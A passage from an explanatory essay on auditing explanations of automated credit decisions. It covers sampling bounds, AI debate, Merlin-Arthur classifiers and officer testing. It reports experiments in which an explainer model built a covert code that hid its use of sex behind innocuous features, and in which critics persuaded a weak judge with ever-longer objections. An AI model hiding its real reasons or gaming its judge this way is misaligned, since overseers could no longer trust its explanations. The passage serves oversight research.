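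The bound holds only if the auditor draws records at random from all the decisions the claim covers. An auditor who reads 300 files from one branch learns only about that branch. The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too low. The bound applies to future decisions only if the model, the screen and the mix of applicants stay much the same.

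The auditor must also recognise every serious omission, which is unlikely when there are two hundred files to read. The last column of the table shows the effect of missing half of them, the most cautious assumption in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). A lender can estimate its own auditor's miss rate by planting known omissions in the sample. Even a perfect auditor would find only display loss by reading the files, so some of them also need to be rerun with changed inputs to look for capture loss.

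The bound for a particular group may be much weaker than the bound for all applicants. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three to each subgroup using that subgroup's size. If only 40 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, the bound for self-employed applicants is about 7%.

If the auditor finds one serious omission in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The lender should still investigate that case, since the same cause may affect others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count can be interpreted only alongside its sampling rule, the behaviour it covers and the accepted risk of error. A report of "no omissions found" should therefore state all three.

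Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare problems, so auditors often want to choose suspicious cases too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests, for example, reading the records of agents that succeeded in surprisingly few steps. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes using an AI system's confidence to choose which decisions to review, while limiting the error rate among the rest. But confidence may be a poor guide to omissions, since Brom found that it didn't predict how well a decision survived deletions. An auditor can use both kinds of sample, as long as only the random one goes into the formula.

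### Letting opposing parties choose what to show

All the cut-offs so far leave the choice of rows to one party. Alternatively, two parties with opposite aims can choose what the overseer sees. One program could be assigned the claim that postcode affected the loan and another the claim that it didn't, with each allowed to show the officer two rows of the full table. The first program would show the postcode row, so the officer would learn what she needed without reading all ten rows, and without anyone having predicted that postcode would matter.

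Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested this idea on handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time.

| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate | Debate when the liar could change its claim |
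|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The test was demanding, because an image counted as correct only if the honest program would win against all nine false labels. But the results depend on the rules. Neither program could fake a pixel, and the last column shows how much accuracy fell when the liar didn't have to commit to a claim. The programs also played close to their best, because they could use the judge itself to simulate thousands of continuations. Debate's central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

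The lying program did especially well at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that allowed programs to reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest program couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have a line. A debate about a loan should therefore let either side show that something is missing.

In theory, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made up of s simple steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks the step without error. It also needs a question that breaks down into steps,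 which "Is this applicant a good risk?" does not. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also a theoretical proposal, tries to deal with arguments that are persuasive but too complicated for a judge to check.

### A guarantee about selected features

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) derived a formal guarantee from a setup in which two opponents select features. A classifier called Arthur sees only a few features of each case. Merlin picks features meant to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana picks features meant to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who picked the features and may answer "Don't know".

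Let e be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right class with Merlin's features, and m the rate at which Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is worse. The guarantee concerns *precision*, the average chance that another case with the same selected features belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, then

precision ≥ 1 − e − (κm/α) / (1 − e + κm/α)

α compares Morgana's skill at finding useful features with Merlin's. κ measures a particular kind of correlation, and is large when certain features are packed into a few cases of one class but spread across many cases of the other. If e is 5%, m is 2%, and α and κ are both 1, precision is at least 93%. If κ is 6, the guarantee drops to 84%, and if Morgana is also only half as successful as Merlin, it drops to 75%.

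Their most relevant test was a simulated hiring system, which they trained to accept only men. Merlin could send one feature per person and was penalized for sending "sex". When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin and Arthur developed a code in which Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women. Anyone reading those explanations would have seen nothing about sex. When the researchers also trained Arthur to resist Morgana, the code stopped working, because she could send the same features for the wrong people. Merlin then sent "sex" despite the penalty. Under a heavier penalty, Merlin withheld it, and accuracy fell to 45%, about what guessing would achieve.

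This is a stronger defence against a dishonest explainer than any row count, but it has strict conditions. The guarantee applies to decisions between two classes, and nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. An auditor needs a Morgana about as powerful as the company's Merlin. The system that makes the decision must be an Arthur, which sees only the selected features, so the method can't certify explanations of an existing credit model. In a test on handwritten digits, the guarantee became much weaker when Merlin could select only a few pixels, which is a serious drawback for short explanations.

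Merlin can also use correlated features as stand-ins. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the hiring data because both are closely correlated with sex. When they put them back, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex. A lender would have the same difficulty with postcode and nearest branch.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this method by using encoded concepts, but the guarantee it restates from the original work still covers only two classes.

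### Debate experiments since 2025

Recent results for debate are encouraging but uneven. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people were still wrong more than four times in ten after the debate. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance.

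*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model solved coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings tested, it is still a hypothesis that these conditions explain why the critic helped. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one good critique may be all that an overseer needs.

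Critics can exploit a judge too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and persuaded the judge almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words protected the judge from this, though they also kept out some useful detail.

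A weak judge may do better when two models work through their disagreement together than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), collaboration raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

None of these experiments tested whether opposing parties would reveal a hidden factor in a decision. A lender could reasonably try one short critique of each explanation, written by a model with access to the full record, but it should test the critique as it would any other display.

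### Testing the screen on its readers

The last step is to test whether officers reach the right answers with the screen the lender has chosen. The test must include files where the decisive factor is hidden, because almost any screen would pass a test made up only of files it explains well.

The lender can find such files by rerunning past applications with other postcodes. Suppose an applicant scored 0.68, postcode ranked fourth among the factors, and most other postcodes would have put her below the approval line of 0.65. Postcode decided the outcome, but a screen listing only the top three factors wouldn't show it. The test also needs files where postcode was decisive and visible, and files where it made no difference. Some files should be close to the approval line, because *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP's explanations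 significantly less well there.

Officers should see these files among their normal work, with the usual time limits. For each file, they say whether postcode changed the decision (yes, no or can't tell) and how confident they are. The software records whether they opened the full account. The lender assigns screens at random, so that different officers see the same file with different screens. Some officers should see the full table, as a baseline.

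With invented numbers, the share of answers that reported an effect of postcode might be:

| Files | Three rows | Three rows, other factors and a postcode line |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode decisive and in the top three | 80% | 84% |
| Postcode decisive but ranked lower | 12% | 82% |
| Postcode made no difference | 8% | 10% |

The three-row screen fails this test. Officers reported an effect 12% of the time when postcode was decisive but hidden and 8% of the time when it made no difference, so the screen gave them almost no information about the hidden cases. An average over all the files could easily have concealed this. If each percentage came from 50 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 82% would be about 69% to 90%. That is precise enough to choose between these two screens but not between two similar ones.

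The second screen is much better, but officers missed 18% of the hidden cases even though the answer was on the screen. Adding rows won't help with those, so the lender should look at the wording and position of the postcode line, and at how many files each officer has to clear.

The remaining answers can show other signs of failure. If officers who see three rows say "no" about hidden cases when they should say "can't tell", they are treating a missing reason as an unimportant one. If they are as confident about those files as about the ones where postcode was visible, the lender can't use their confidence to decide which decisions need a second look. If hardly anyone opens the full account before answering, the lender should judge the screen as if the button weren't there.
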